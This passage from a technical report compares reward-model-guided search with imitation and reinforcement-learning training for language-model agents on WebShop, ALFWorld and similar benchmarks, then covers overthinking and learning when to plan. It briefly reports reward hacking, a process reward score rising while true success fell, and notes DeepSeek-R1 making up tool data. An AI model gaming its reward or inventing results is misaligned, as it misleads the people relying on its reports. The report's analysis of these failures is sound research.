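2. Score the results and keep the best W₁.
3. Sample W₂ next actions for each attempt that remains, which again gives W₁ × W₂ candidates.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until all remaining attempts have ended.

In Xi and colleagues' version, the software then returns the attempt with the highest final score.

### A small beam search by hand

Here is the banana-chip purchase with a beam width of 2 and an expansion width of 2. The scores are invented. To keep the example simple, suppose that the store has no back button and that only the banana crisps can satisfy the whole request. The policy proposes four first actions on the results page:

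| First action | Score if the model is accurate | Score if it misjudges the crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Click the banana crisps | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Go to the next page of results | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Click a product that is not banana chips | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Click the strawberry banana crisps | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the model is accurate, the search keeps the banana crisps and the next page, and samples two further actions from each:

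| Attempt so far | Second action | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana crisps | Choose "apple cinnamon" | 0.75 | Yes |
| Banana crisps | Choose "pack of 16" | 0.70 | Yes |
| Next page | Click another banana snack | 0.45 | No |
| Next page | Go to the following page | 0.30 | No |

Both remaining attempts began with the same click. Beam search keeps the best two candidates overall, even if both came from the same attempt, so the attempts it keeps can quickly become similar. That does no harm here because both can still end in the right purchase.

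Suppose the reward model gives the banana crisps only 0.30, a plausible mistake since the results page doesn't mention the apple cinnamon flavour. The search keeps the next page (0.40) and the wrong product (0.35), and drops the only path to full success. A beam width of 3 would have kept that path. At the second step, all four candidates may get poor scores, but the search still has to keep two. Sampling more actions from the remaining attempts can't recover the dropped path.

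Best-of-N is less prone to this kind of error because it runs every attempt to the end. If one of the eight attempts clicks on the crisps and finishes the purchase, the reward model can judge a trajectory that shows the flavour and the size. But best-of-N also spends time finishing purchases that went wrong at the first click.

Tree search is another way to recover from early mistakes, because it keeps unexplored options and can return to them later. Best-first search always continues from the highest-scoring untried action in the tree. In the example, it would return to the banana crisps once every other untried action scored below 0.30. Monte Carlo tree search repeats the four stages that Xia and colleagues used for labelling, and gives extra weight to branches it has rarely visited. Both methods require the agent to be able to return to earlier pages.

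### Copying and undoing the environment

In mathematics, a search can easily return to an earlier step of a written solution. Each state is text, so the software can copy it or cut off its last step with almost no computation. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) runs beam search on such solutions with a beam width of 4 and expansion widths of 4, 8 and 12.

An agent also changes things outside the text. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files, installs packages and edits code. Removing these commands from the agent's history doesn't undo them. Best-of-N needs N copies of the starting environment, which are fairly simple to make. Beam search and tree search also need copies of the environment partway through an attempt, including any running programs. If the software restores only the files, a running program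 may still hold data in memory that no longer exists on disk.

Dong and colleagues measured how long it takes to save and restore a coding agent's environment:

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and repeat its actions | – | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox, the paper's own system, is much faster than the older systems because it stores only what changed since the last save. In tree search on SWE-bench, managing the environment took 39–51% of total time with the older systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes the same problem in other interactive tools, such as chip-design software, where agents without a quick way to copy a live session either explore fewer alternatives or use a lot of time and memory.

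Fast copying alone doesn't make branching worthwhile. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) saved complete snapshots of a coding agent's machine and branched new attempts from the promising ones. They compared this with starting from scratch on five Terminal-Bench tasks, with five runs per task and the same token budget. Starting from scratch succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, while branching succeeded in 6.

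They give several reasons. The first attempt and its branches shared one token budget, so some ran out. Each new agent had to work out what the previous one had been doing. Some snapshots contained a plausible but wrong solution, and the new agent kept editing around it. The software also chose snapshots by crude signs of progress, such as file edits and test activity. A trained reward model might have chosen better, so the result isn't direct evidence against reward-guided search. The experiment is small and uses one fairly cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Still, Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots they tested, and had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

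Branching did better on a custom-built task in which the important progress was in a database that version control doesn't track. With full snapshots, four of five runs succeeded. Restoring only the code changes never worked, and neither did starting over.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo an effect on the outside world. In a real shop, buying the chips eight times would place eight orders. The search has to stop before such an action or choose it without trying it first.

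### Scoring actions before taking them

A reward model can score an action before the agent carries it out. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that this lowers performance only slightly. Their reward model takes the history and the proposed action as input, but not the action's result. When they added the result, the average score over nine kinds of task rose only from 61.5 to 62.0. A reward model can apparently predict many consequences without seeing them, at least in these fairly simple environments.

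Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, built a tree search for websites on this idea. At each step, GPT-4o proposes up to three actions. GPT-4o also scores them, so the verifier here is a prompted model and not a trained one. It first writes a checklist of sub-goals for the task. For each proposed action, it then estimates how likely each sub-goal is to be done or in progress:

score = average over the checklist of P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress)

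If several proposals amount to the same action, the software merges them and adds up their scores. Two such proposals scoring 0.4 each therefore beat a single one scoring 0.5, so the choice depends partly on how often the policy proposes an action.

WebOperator separates safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a link, from destructive ones, such as submitting a form that changes data on the server. Simple rules flag most button clicks and Enter key presses as risky before they run, and the search tries safe actions first. After each action, WebOperator checks the network traffic to see whether the action was destructive, which was true of only about 37% of the flagged actions. If the action was destructive, WebOperator discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page.

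To return to an earlier page, WebOperator opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest saved address and repeats the few actions needed from there. It compares each page with its stored copy along the way and abandons the return if they differ. About 40% of the successful WebArena tasks involved at least one such return.

Dihan and colleagues added the parts one after another and tested each version on a 155-task subset of WebArena:

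| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 47.7% | 74 |
| + only valid actions | 53.5% | 83 |
| + several varied candidates, merged | 54.8% | 85 |
| + plain tree search | 51.6% | 80 |
| + handling of destructive actions, saved addresses | 51.6% | 80 |
| + rules for which action to try next | 58.7% | 91 |
| + returning through a second tab | 60.0% | 93 |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse. Most of the later gain came from the rules for choosing which action to try next, which are based on the type of action and the progress of the search as well as the score. Filtering out invalid actions, which involves no search, helped almost as much. With only 155 tasks, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

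*Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes GuidNav, a simpler system that uses a trained reward model for step-level best-of-N on phones and websites. The policy proposes three actions based on a screenshot, and the reward model picks one. The reward model's training data included human demonstrations, with every action labelled 1, and model-generated actions that the researchers labelled automatically.

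Their most useful result is a comparison with a perfect selector, which picks the correct action whenever it is one of the three candidates. The table shows the share of single steps that each method got right.

| Test | Without the reward model | With the reward model | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | 34.0% | 38.9% | 53.7% |
| GUI Odyssey (GPT-4o) | 22.7% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
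| Mind2Web | 47.1% | 49.2% | 60.4% |

On the Android tasks, the policy's first choice was right 34.0% of the time, but the right action was somewhere in its list 53.7% of the time. A better selector could therefore add almost 20 points without any change to the policy. The reward model achieved about a quarter of this on the two phone tests and a sixth on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. In the other 46.3% of Android steps, no selector could have helped, because none of the three actions matched the human's. (Some of those actions may have been perfectly good alternatives, which this kind of test counts as wrong.)

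The reward model looks better when tested alone, with 78.8% accuracy at telling correct actions from random ones on 500 steps. But random actions are easier to reject than the policy's own wrong suggestions, which usually look sensible.

Hu and colleagues also tested GuidNav on 120 live Android tasks, with people judging the results. It succeeded on 58.1% of them, compared with 40.3% for the plainly prompted agent. (The "around 33%" increase in their abstract is relative to another baseline, which retried after failures and reached 43.7%.) The gain is much larger than the five points on single steps, which makes sense if one wrong action can make a whole task fail. A live agent can also succeed by a different route from the one the human took.

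## Which is more accurate on the same tasks?

Search with a good reward model beats imitation-trained agents in most published comparisons, often by more than ten points. There is much less evidence comparing it with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and that evidence tends to favor reinforcement learning.

### Search against imitation

Xi and colleagues compared search and training on the same models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. One agent was trained on expert trajectories, and another on its own successful trajectories (rejection-sampling fine-tuning). Both attempted each task once and always took the model's most likely output. The search agents ran beam search with beam and expansion widths both set to 2, 4 or 8. The tasks were WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items from recipes. The table shows average rewards for BabyAI and success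 rates for the other two.

| Method | WebShop, 3B | BabyAI, 3B | TextCraft, 3B | WebShop, 0.5B | BabyAI, 0.5B | TextCraft, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 54.4 | 32.9 |
| AgentPRM, 2 × 2 | 61.0 | 84.4 | 47.4 | 30.5 | 82.9 | 28.8 |
| AgentPRM, 4 × 4 | 72.5 | 89.6 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 87.7 | 29.9 |
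| AgentPRM, 8 × 8 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 90.4 | 32.9 |
| Outcome reward model, 8 × 8 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 | 8.0 | 78.8 | 27.8 |

With the 3B model, even the smallest AgentPRM search beat both trained agents on all three tasks. The largest search solved 55 of the 97 TextCraft tasks, compared with 35 for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On WebShop it led by 28 points, far too large a gap to be due to chance. (The paper reports 100 WebShop test tasks, but its half-point success rates fit 200, not 100.) Plain best-of-8 reached 64.5% on WebShop, so the advantage doesn't depend on beam search.

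The 0.5B results are more mixed. On WebShop, the 2 × 2 search did no better than supervised fine-tuning and worse than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On TextCraft, scoring up to 64 candidates at every step only tied with the better of the two trained agents. A model this small may rarely propose a workable sequence of crafting steps, which would leave the selector few good candidates.

Search with the outcome reward model performed poorly on WebShop. The 0.5B agent's success rate was 19.5% at 2 × 2, 18.5% at 4 × 4 and 8.0% at 8 × 8, far below both trained agents. An outcome reward model learns from finished trajectories, but beam search uses it to score unfinished ones. A wider search probably does worse because it has more chances to find an action that the reward model overrates. Yet the same kind of reward model more than doubled the 0.5B agent's BabyAI score, so whether it helps or harms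 depends on the task.

### Stronger trained agents

Xia and colleagues compared search with a wider range of published agents. Their own policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to imitate expert trajectories on three benchmarks. The WebShop numbers here are average rewards out of 100, so they are not comparable with the success rates above.

| Agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
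|---|---|---|---|
| Their policy, one attempt | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Their policy, best-of-5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
| Their policy, 5 × 5 beam search | 75.3 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| StepAgent | 67.6 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| ETO | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| MPO | – | 79.1 | 80.8 |

On ALFWorld, choosing among five attempts (best-of-5) solved 31 more of the 134 games than a single attempt. Beam search scored highest on every benchmark, but on SciWorld it beat MPO by only 1.8 points, and best-of-5 scored below MPO.

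*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the strongest rival on WebShop and ALFWorld, is itself a search method that uses step-level best-of-N. It labels each training action with the best result found after it, whereas Xia and colleagues use an average. For example, if the purchases that follow a click earn 1, 0.5 and 0, *QLASS* labels the click 1 (before any discounting), while the average is 0.5.

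The comparison also favours Xia and colleagues' method because its base model is newer. Their table lists Llama 3 8B for every method, but the QLASS row matches Lin and colleagues' published scores for Llama 2 7B. QLASS gained 7.2 points on WebShop, 15.6 on ALFWorld and 13.4 on SciWorld over its own starting policy. Best-of-5 gained 9.6, 23.2 and 9.5, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than in the table.

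Lin and colleagues also tested several training methods on their own Llama 2 model. The ALFWorld and SciWorld results below are for test cases unlike those in training.

| Agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.2 | 53.0 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 63.6 | 66.4 | 54.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64.2 | 29.1 | 51.7 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 72.4 | 65.0 |
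| Best-of-6, chosen by the true reward | 67.9 | 69.4 | 57.6 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 82.8 | 66.4 |

ETO trains the policy on pairs of better and worse trajectories, so it also learns from failures, and it acts without search. It scored within three points of QLASS on WebShop and within two on SciWorld. With a larger Llama 2 model, the SciWorld gap was 0.7 points. QLASS had a clear lead on ALFWorld, where it solved about 14 more games than ETO.

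ETO did even better in a test with fewer expert examples. When Lin and colleagues cut the WebShop demonstrations from 1,938 to 1,000, the imitating agent's score fell to 21.7. Always picking the best of six attempts raised it only to 47.1, while ETO, which trains on failures, reached 66.7, and QLASS, which guides the agent at every step, reached 67.3.

The reinforcement learning result in the table is a weak test of the method. The agent's ALFWorld score fell from 67.2 to 29.1 during training, which suggests a failed run more than a limit of the method.

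In another experiment, Xia and colleagues left the policy untrained and averaged its scores over nine kinds of task. It scored 52.7 alone, 61.5 with best-of-5 and 63.3 with beam search. ATLAS, an agent that imitates the critical steps of expert trajectories, scored 64.9. (The abstract's four-point lead over "the top general agent" is a lead over AgentGym, which scored 59.3.)

ATLAS had trained on seven of the nine tasks and the reward model on three. Of the three tasks both had trained on, ATLAS was well ahead on WebShop and ALFWorld, and beam search was ahead on SciWorld. On the two tasks neither had seen, search led by 11 and 26 points. For a known task, training the policy on it is hard to beat with search over an untrained policy.

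Xia and colleagues also compared training only the policy with training only the reward model on similar amounts of data, and found that training the reward model helped more. They averaged the results over the same nine tasks, most of which were new to both models, and the reward model still chose from five attempts.

### What about reinforcement learning?

Most of the trained agents compared so far learned by imitation and got one attempt per task, while the search agents could score up to 64 candidates at each step. All the agents in Xi and colleagues' comparison wrote some reasoning before acting, so written reasoning doesn't explain their differences in accuracy. None of the comparisons includes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

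Results from other papers suggest such a rival would be much stronger. *TAPO* (2026) and *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) report scores on the same benchmarks for agents trained by reinforcement learning. GRPO is the group-based update described earlier, and TAPO and HGPO are newer training methods.

| Agent | WebShop score | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
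| Xi and colleagues, 3B, 8 × 8 beam search | – | 76.0 | – |
| Xia and colleagues, 8B, 5 × 5 beam search | 75.3 | – | 96.3 |
| GRPO, 1.5B | 75.8 | 56.8 | – |
| GRPO with TAPO, 1.5B | 81.2 | 66.2 | – |
| HGPO, 1.5B | 90.6 | 78.1 | 92.1 |
| HGPO, 7B | 88.5 | 79.3 | 95.2 |

Even the plain GRPO agent matches the WebShop score of a model five times its size that uses beam search. The HGPO agents score far higher, and their success rate is slightly above that of the largest AgentPRM search. On ALFWorld, search and training both get close to the maximum.

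This is only a rough comparison because the base models differ, and the test cases and turn limits may too. Xi and colleagues allow six turns per purchase, while *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), another paper on reinforcement learning for these benchmarks, allows 15. Its agents write reasoning before every action, but the scores don't show how much the reasoning contributes.

### One model, both treatments

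Choudhury comes closest to a direct test. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters first imitated example trajectories and then solved 64.9% of the ALFWorld test games. Choudhury trained a reward model on this policy's attempts and used it in two ways:

- choosing the best of 16 candidate actions at each step, which raised the success rate to 67.9%
- training the policy by reinforcement learning, which raised it to 73.9% without any selection

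That is four extra games out of 134 for search and 12 for training. After two more rounds of training, each with an updated reward model, the policy reached 88.1% on its own.

The eight-game difference after the first round could still be luck, and the budgets weren't equal. Training needed computation that search didn't, but search needed 16 candidates at every step of every new task. Sixteen may also have been too few, because the early policies improved most when Choudhury allowed more.

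The gain from search is surprisingly small compared with the 23 points that Xia and colleagues gained on ALFWorld from five whole attempts, although their starting policy was only a little better than Choudhury's. The reward models may explain the difference, or it may be easier to judge a finished game than a single action.

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of reasoning and selection separately, although its agents learned by imitation. The agents used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can read images, for household tasks in a simulated home. Two copies of the model learned to imitate the same actions, but one also learned to write reasoning before each action, using examples written by OpenAI's o3.

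For selection, Singhi and colleagues sampled 16 actions at each step from the copy that reasons. The verifier, built on the same small model, generated a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict five times for each action, and the agent took the action with the most yes verdicts. To train the verifier, they used o3 to generate plausible mistakes, such as trying to pick up a tennis racket before finding it.

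| Version | Average success rate | Several objects to rearrange | Extra irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Trained to reason | 65% | 64% | 85% |
| Trained to reason, untrained verifier | 64% | 65% | 85% |
| Trained to reason, trained verifier | 71% | 82% | 92% |

On average, reasoning added seven points and the trained verifier another six. With 800 test instructions, neither gain is likely to be due to chance. Reasoning helped most on instructions that were hard to interpret, such as those with irrelevant text or a condition. The verifier helped most on tasks that required rearranging several objects, where reasoning alone had not helped.

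This is better evidence for training an agent to reason than the WebArena results discussed earlier, which had no matching version without reasoning. The verifier's gain is harder to compare with the gain from reasoning, because Singhi and colleagues didn't test a verifier on the policy without reasoning. Better training might also have prevented some of the mistakes the verifier caught.

Sampling explains only part of the verifier's gain. On EB-ALFRED, another set of household tasks, Singhi and colleagues gave the policy the same number of model calls and let it choose by majority vote. The policy improved, but less than it did with the verifier.

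On those 300 tasks, the 3B policy trained to reason solved 44% without any search. A 72B model not trained on the task solved 30% alone, and 38% when the trained 3B verifier chose its actions. As with ATLAS, training a model to imitate examples of the task was more accurate than search over a model without that training, even though the larger model here had 24 times as many parameters.

No 2026 study found for this report tests both methods on the same base model with equal budgets. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) covers part of this comparison. It runs tree search with strict limits of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens, and one of its policies is Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length. But the experiment turns this reasoning off because it would use up much of the budget. A run at the same limits with reasoning on and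 search off would have given a more direct comparison.

### Why imitation falls behind

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that learning from rewards makes better use of test-time compute than imitation does. It considers two ways of using n training examples to improve a base model that can write at most H tokens per answer.

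The imitating learner gets n correct solutions from an expert but no rewards. The other learner has no access to the expert, so it samples n solutions from the base model and gets a reward for each. It then finds all the verifiers that fit these rewards well and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across them.

The reward is 0 for each token until the solution reaches the correct answer and 1 for each token from then on, so the total depends on speed as well as accuracy. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a solution that reaches the correct answer after 400 has a total reward of about 600.

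The theorem makes two assumptions about the base model:

- Its solutions vary a lot. The measure is σ, where σ² adds up, over all positions in the text, how much the expected reward varies with the choice of the next token. The theorem assumes that σ grows in proportion to H.
- It sometimes does clearly better than its own average. With at least a fixed probability c, a sampled solution must beat the model's average reward on that problem by σ√κ, where κ limits how far the expert may differ from the base model.

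Setlur and colleagues call the first property heterogeneity and the second anti-concentration. Under these assumptions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the learners fall short of the expert by:

- imitation: at least H/√n in the worst case
- learning from rewards: at most H/(c × n)

If the token limit H and the amount of data n are both 10,000, the shortfall, ignoring c, is about 100 for imitation and 1 for learning from rewards. If H and n are both 40,000, the shortfalls are about 200 and 1. The gap therefore grows as √H when the data grow in proportion to the token limit.

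Imitation is difficult here because the expert's solutions vary so much. Some reach the answer quickly and others take a long detour, and the learner has no rewards to distinguish them. Training with rewards can favour the quick solutions, as long as the base model produces some.

The lower bound for imitation is a worst case, so it shows only that some experts are hard to imitate. The growing gap is also in total reward, which has a maximum of H. In the example, the guaranteed gap doubles in absolute terms but falls from about 1% of the maximum to 0.5%. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee a growing lead in the share of problems solved. Setlur and colleagues argue that the lead does include newly solved problems, because with a large enough token limit the best expert can improve only by solving more problems.

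They also tested the assumptions. In a toy problem where a model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, reinforcement learning beat imitation when the base model's solutions varied a lot, but lost when they varied little, mainly because the verifier became less accurate. In mathematics, best-of-N with a verifier beat S1, a model trained to imitate long reasoning, at a range of token budgets. All of these results concern written solutions. The theorem doesn't cover environments that change in response to an agent's actions.

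The theorem groups reinforcement learning and search together because both use rewards. Setlur and colleagues state that they don't study the difference between training a model to search in its own reasoning and running a search around the model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning counts as imitation in their scheme because it copies successful attempts and discards failures.

The agent results fit this quite well. Search beat both kinds of imitation by a wide margin in most of Xi and colleagues' tests, but ETO, which also learns from failures, nearly matched QLASS on two of three benchmarks. The theorem gives no reason to expect search to beat an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

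### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards and tree search

DeepSeek tried both methods while developing R1 and listed them as unsuccessful attempts in the first version of its report. It gave three reasons for dropping process reward models:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
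- It leads to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by its success in the board game program AlphaZero. But there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a chess game, so the team limited how many continuations the search could try from each point. This limit could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. The search also relied on a model to score unfinished answers, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a good one.

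DeepSeek objected mainly to using these methods in training. It still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, and thought tree search could improve results at test time. Its experience is therefore good evidence for simple rewards in reinforcement learning, but weak evidence against search with a reward model.

Some of the problems are also smaller for agents, because each action is a natural step that researchers can label by how the task turns out, without judging whether it was "correct". Lin and colleagues argue that agents need step rewards because they often waste actions that a final reward can't pinpoint. In their example, an ALFWorld agent cools a lettuce and puts it on the countertop as requested, but then keeps opening and closing the fridge until it runs out of steps. QLASS gives closing the fridge a value of only 0.10 and finishes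 the task.

Reward hacking still occurs. In one of Choudhury's training runs, the process reward model's score kept rising while the true success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Updating the reward model between rounds helped, but it required the extra work that DeepSeek had wanted to avoid.

*TreeRL* (2025) does not need a separately trained process reward model. It runs tree search during reinforcement learning and takes step rewards from the current policy's search results, so the rewards update as the policy changes. It performed better than ordinary reinforcement learning with independent samples.

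The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) still lists reward quality and computation as the two main bottlenecks at test time. It also says that automatic labelling works only in narrow domains such as mathematics, which seems too pessimistic given the agent results above.

Verifiers may add little to the accuracy of strong current agents. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) adds a trained verifier to a coding agent that runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of DeepSeek's newer models. The agent solved 72.6% of its tasks alone and at best just under 74.3% with the verifier. When a general 4-billion-parameter model checked every step instead, the agent did no better than it did alone.

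## When does more reasoning before each action stop helping?

Longer reasoning helps an agent when the right action follows from what it has already seen. It stops helping when the agent needs a fact it can get only from the environment, and it can do harm if the agent acts on a guess instead of checking. Several studies of models from 2024 and 2025 found that agents reasoned too much. The leading models of 2026 still gain accuracy from more reasoning on several agent benchmarks, though the last increase in reasoning often adds little.

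### One long chain or many short ones

In some problems, each step depends on the result of the previous one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a very simple example in *Let Me Think!*. A model reads a shuffled list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks, and must decide which of two target points is in the same network as a given starting point. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

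To analyse this, they assume that each step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of one point. If each network is a single path of L connections, then:

- L − 1 lookups are enough to find the right answer every time
- with (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly 1/2

On a path of 100 connections, a chain of 99 lookups always succeeds, while a chain of 49 does no better than a coin toss. Large reasoning models given this problem didn't benefit from a majority vote over many chains until each chain reached a minimum length.

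Their other theorem concerns networks with d junctions in a row, where two routes, of lengths l and 2l, lead to each next junction. The model can only look up points it has already reached. With slightly more than 2ld lookups, one chain almost always succeeds if d is large. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld, one chain barely beats guessing, and the number of chains needed for a majority vote grows exponentially with d. Making up for a chain that is about a quarter shorter can therefore take a very large number of extra samples.

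Small models trained from scratch behaved much as the theory predicts. On networks with dead ends and a depth of five, a model trained on complete explorations, including wrong turns, found a valid path every time, while a model trained only on shortest paths scored 0.0%. The second model had to guess which branch led onwards, and the chance of guessing right throughout is 1 / (3 × 4⁴), or 1 in 768. Even with a perfect verifier, a 90% chance of finding the path would require about 1,770 samples.

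The long chain does better than independent samples because the model can notice a dead end and go back, whereas it can't use the mistakes in one sample to improve another. Training can also teach a model to backtrack. Mirtaheri and colleagues applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning to a model trained on direct paths. In four rounds, the share of valid paths on a smaller network rose from 21% to 92%, and the chains grew longer.

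The result applies less to beam search or step-level best-of-N, where each step builds on the one before. An agent can also do serial work without writing out its reasoning, by following a path click by click. Mirtaheri and colleagues write that once chains are long enough, adding samples becomes more efficient than adding length, although in their own small models a longer chain always did better at the same total number of tokens.

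### Facts that reasoning can't supply

In the network problem, the model is given every connection, but an agent usually lacks some of the information it needs. In the banana-chip purchase, for example, the results page doesn't show whether the crisps come in apple cinnamon. The agent can't work this out by reasoning longer, but it can find out with one click.

A reasoning model may fill such a gap by inventing the answer. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, compared three ordinary models with five reasoning models on nine agent tasks. Here are four of the models on five of the tasks, all using the ReAct format:

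| Model | Writing a plan | Calling a tool correctly | ALFWorld | WebShop | Questions needing several searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 81.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 82.9% | 94.5% | 70.9% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 93.6% | 16.2% | 83.6% | 78.2% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 90.9% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 76.4% | 30.9% |

The two reasoning models did far better at writing plans, where the task states the goal and constraints in advance. They had no clear advantage in ALFWorld or WebShop, where much of the information comes from acting. DeepSeek-R1 scored very poorly at calling tools because it tended to make up data when it had no real result. Zhou and colleagues also saw reasoning models write out several future actions together with imagined observations. Reasoning models don't always have trouble with tools, since Claude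 3.7 Sonnet called them about as well as the ordinary models did.

Most of these tasks had only 55 test cases, so gaps of five or ten points are weak evidence. The models also differ in many ways besides whether they reason.

Another test removed the written thoughts before each action while keeping the model the same. Accuracy rose in seven of twelve comparisons and fell in five. Without written thoughts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 87.3% on WebShop but fell from 94.5% to 83.6% on ALFWorld. The WebShop result is the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found with an older model in 2022. Written thoughts seem more useful in a game like ALFWorld, where the agent has to keep track of subgoals, than in a short purchase on WebShop. For the reasoning models, the test may have removed only the visible thoughts.

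### Overthinking in software work

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, tried to measure how often agents reason when they should be acting. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and analysed 4,018 trajectories (their results section says 3,908). By overthinking they mean relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They describe three patterns:

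- Analysis paralysis: the agent writes ever more elaborate plans and hardly acts on them.
- Rogue actions: after an error, the agent issues several commands at once, each of which assumes that the one before it worked.
- Premature disengagement: the agent stops because of what it expects to happen, without checking.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without access to whether the fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

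Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. Each extra point on the score went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 lower among non-reasoning models. But this is only a correlation. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores and would be expected to fail more often anyway. A hard bug could also cause both a long, fruitless plan and a failed attempt.

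Comparing two settings of the same model is more informative. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of tasks for $1,400 at high reasoning effort and 21.0% for $400 at low effort. The high-effort agent also had a slightly lower overthinking score, 2.43 against 2.77. The study suggests that reasoning can be harmful when it replaces action, but gives little reason to think that long reasoning is harmful in itself.

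Cuadron and colleagues also used the overthinking score as a verifier. They ran o1 several times at low effort and kept the attempt with the lowest score. With two attempts this solved 27.3% of tasks for $800, and with three it solved 30.3% for $1,200. That matches one high-effort attempt at a somewhat lower price. Both prices are exact multiples of $400, so they probably exclude the cost of running the judge, which has to read every trajectory.

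Changing the interface made a bigger difference than either method. When high-effort o1 issued its commands through its built-in function calling, a structured format for using tools, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of the apparent overthinking may have been trouble with the command format. On another tool-use benchmark, though, the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%.

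### Learning when to plan

If some steps need reasoning and others don't, an agent could learn to tell them apart. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained one to do so. At each step the model either writes a new plan and then acts, or acts straight away under its existing plan. A new plan is worth writing if

V(new plan) − V(old plan) > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

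where V is the future reward the agent can expect under a plan, averaged over the new plans it might write. Instability means the harm from changing course too often, such as walking back and forth between two goals. The agent never calculates any of this. Reinforcement learning rewards it for doing well in the task, and an optional penalty charges it for each token of planning. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, for instance, a 50-token plan has to raise the expected reward by more than 0.05 to be worthwhile.

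Paglieri and colleagues used two environments. In the first, the agent has to find a target in a graph but sees only the area around its current position. The second is Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game with 22 achievements, such as making tools and finding diamonds.

They first prompted Llama 3.3 70B, without training it, to plan at fixed intervals. In both environments, planning every few steps worked better than planning at every step or never. In the graph environment, the agent that planned at every step turned back most often, which is consistent with instability.

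The training data came from 1,024 games of Crafter played by the 70B model, which planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. Two copies of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate these games, one writing both the plans and the actions and the other only the actions. Both copies were then trained further with reinforcement learning. The scores below are shares of the maximum reward in Crafter.

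| Agent | Planning | Score | Tokens written per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, prompted | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, prompted | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, prompted | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, after imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, after imitation | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
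| 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
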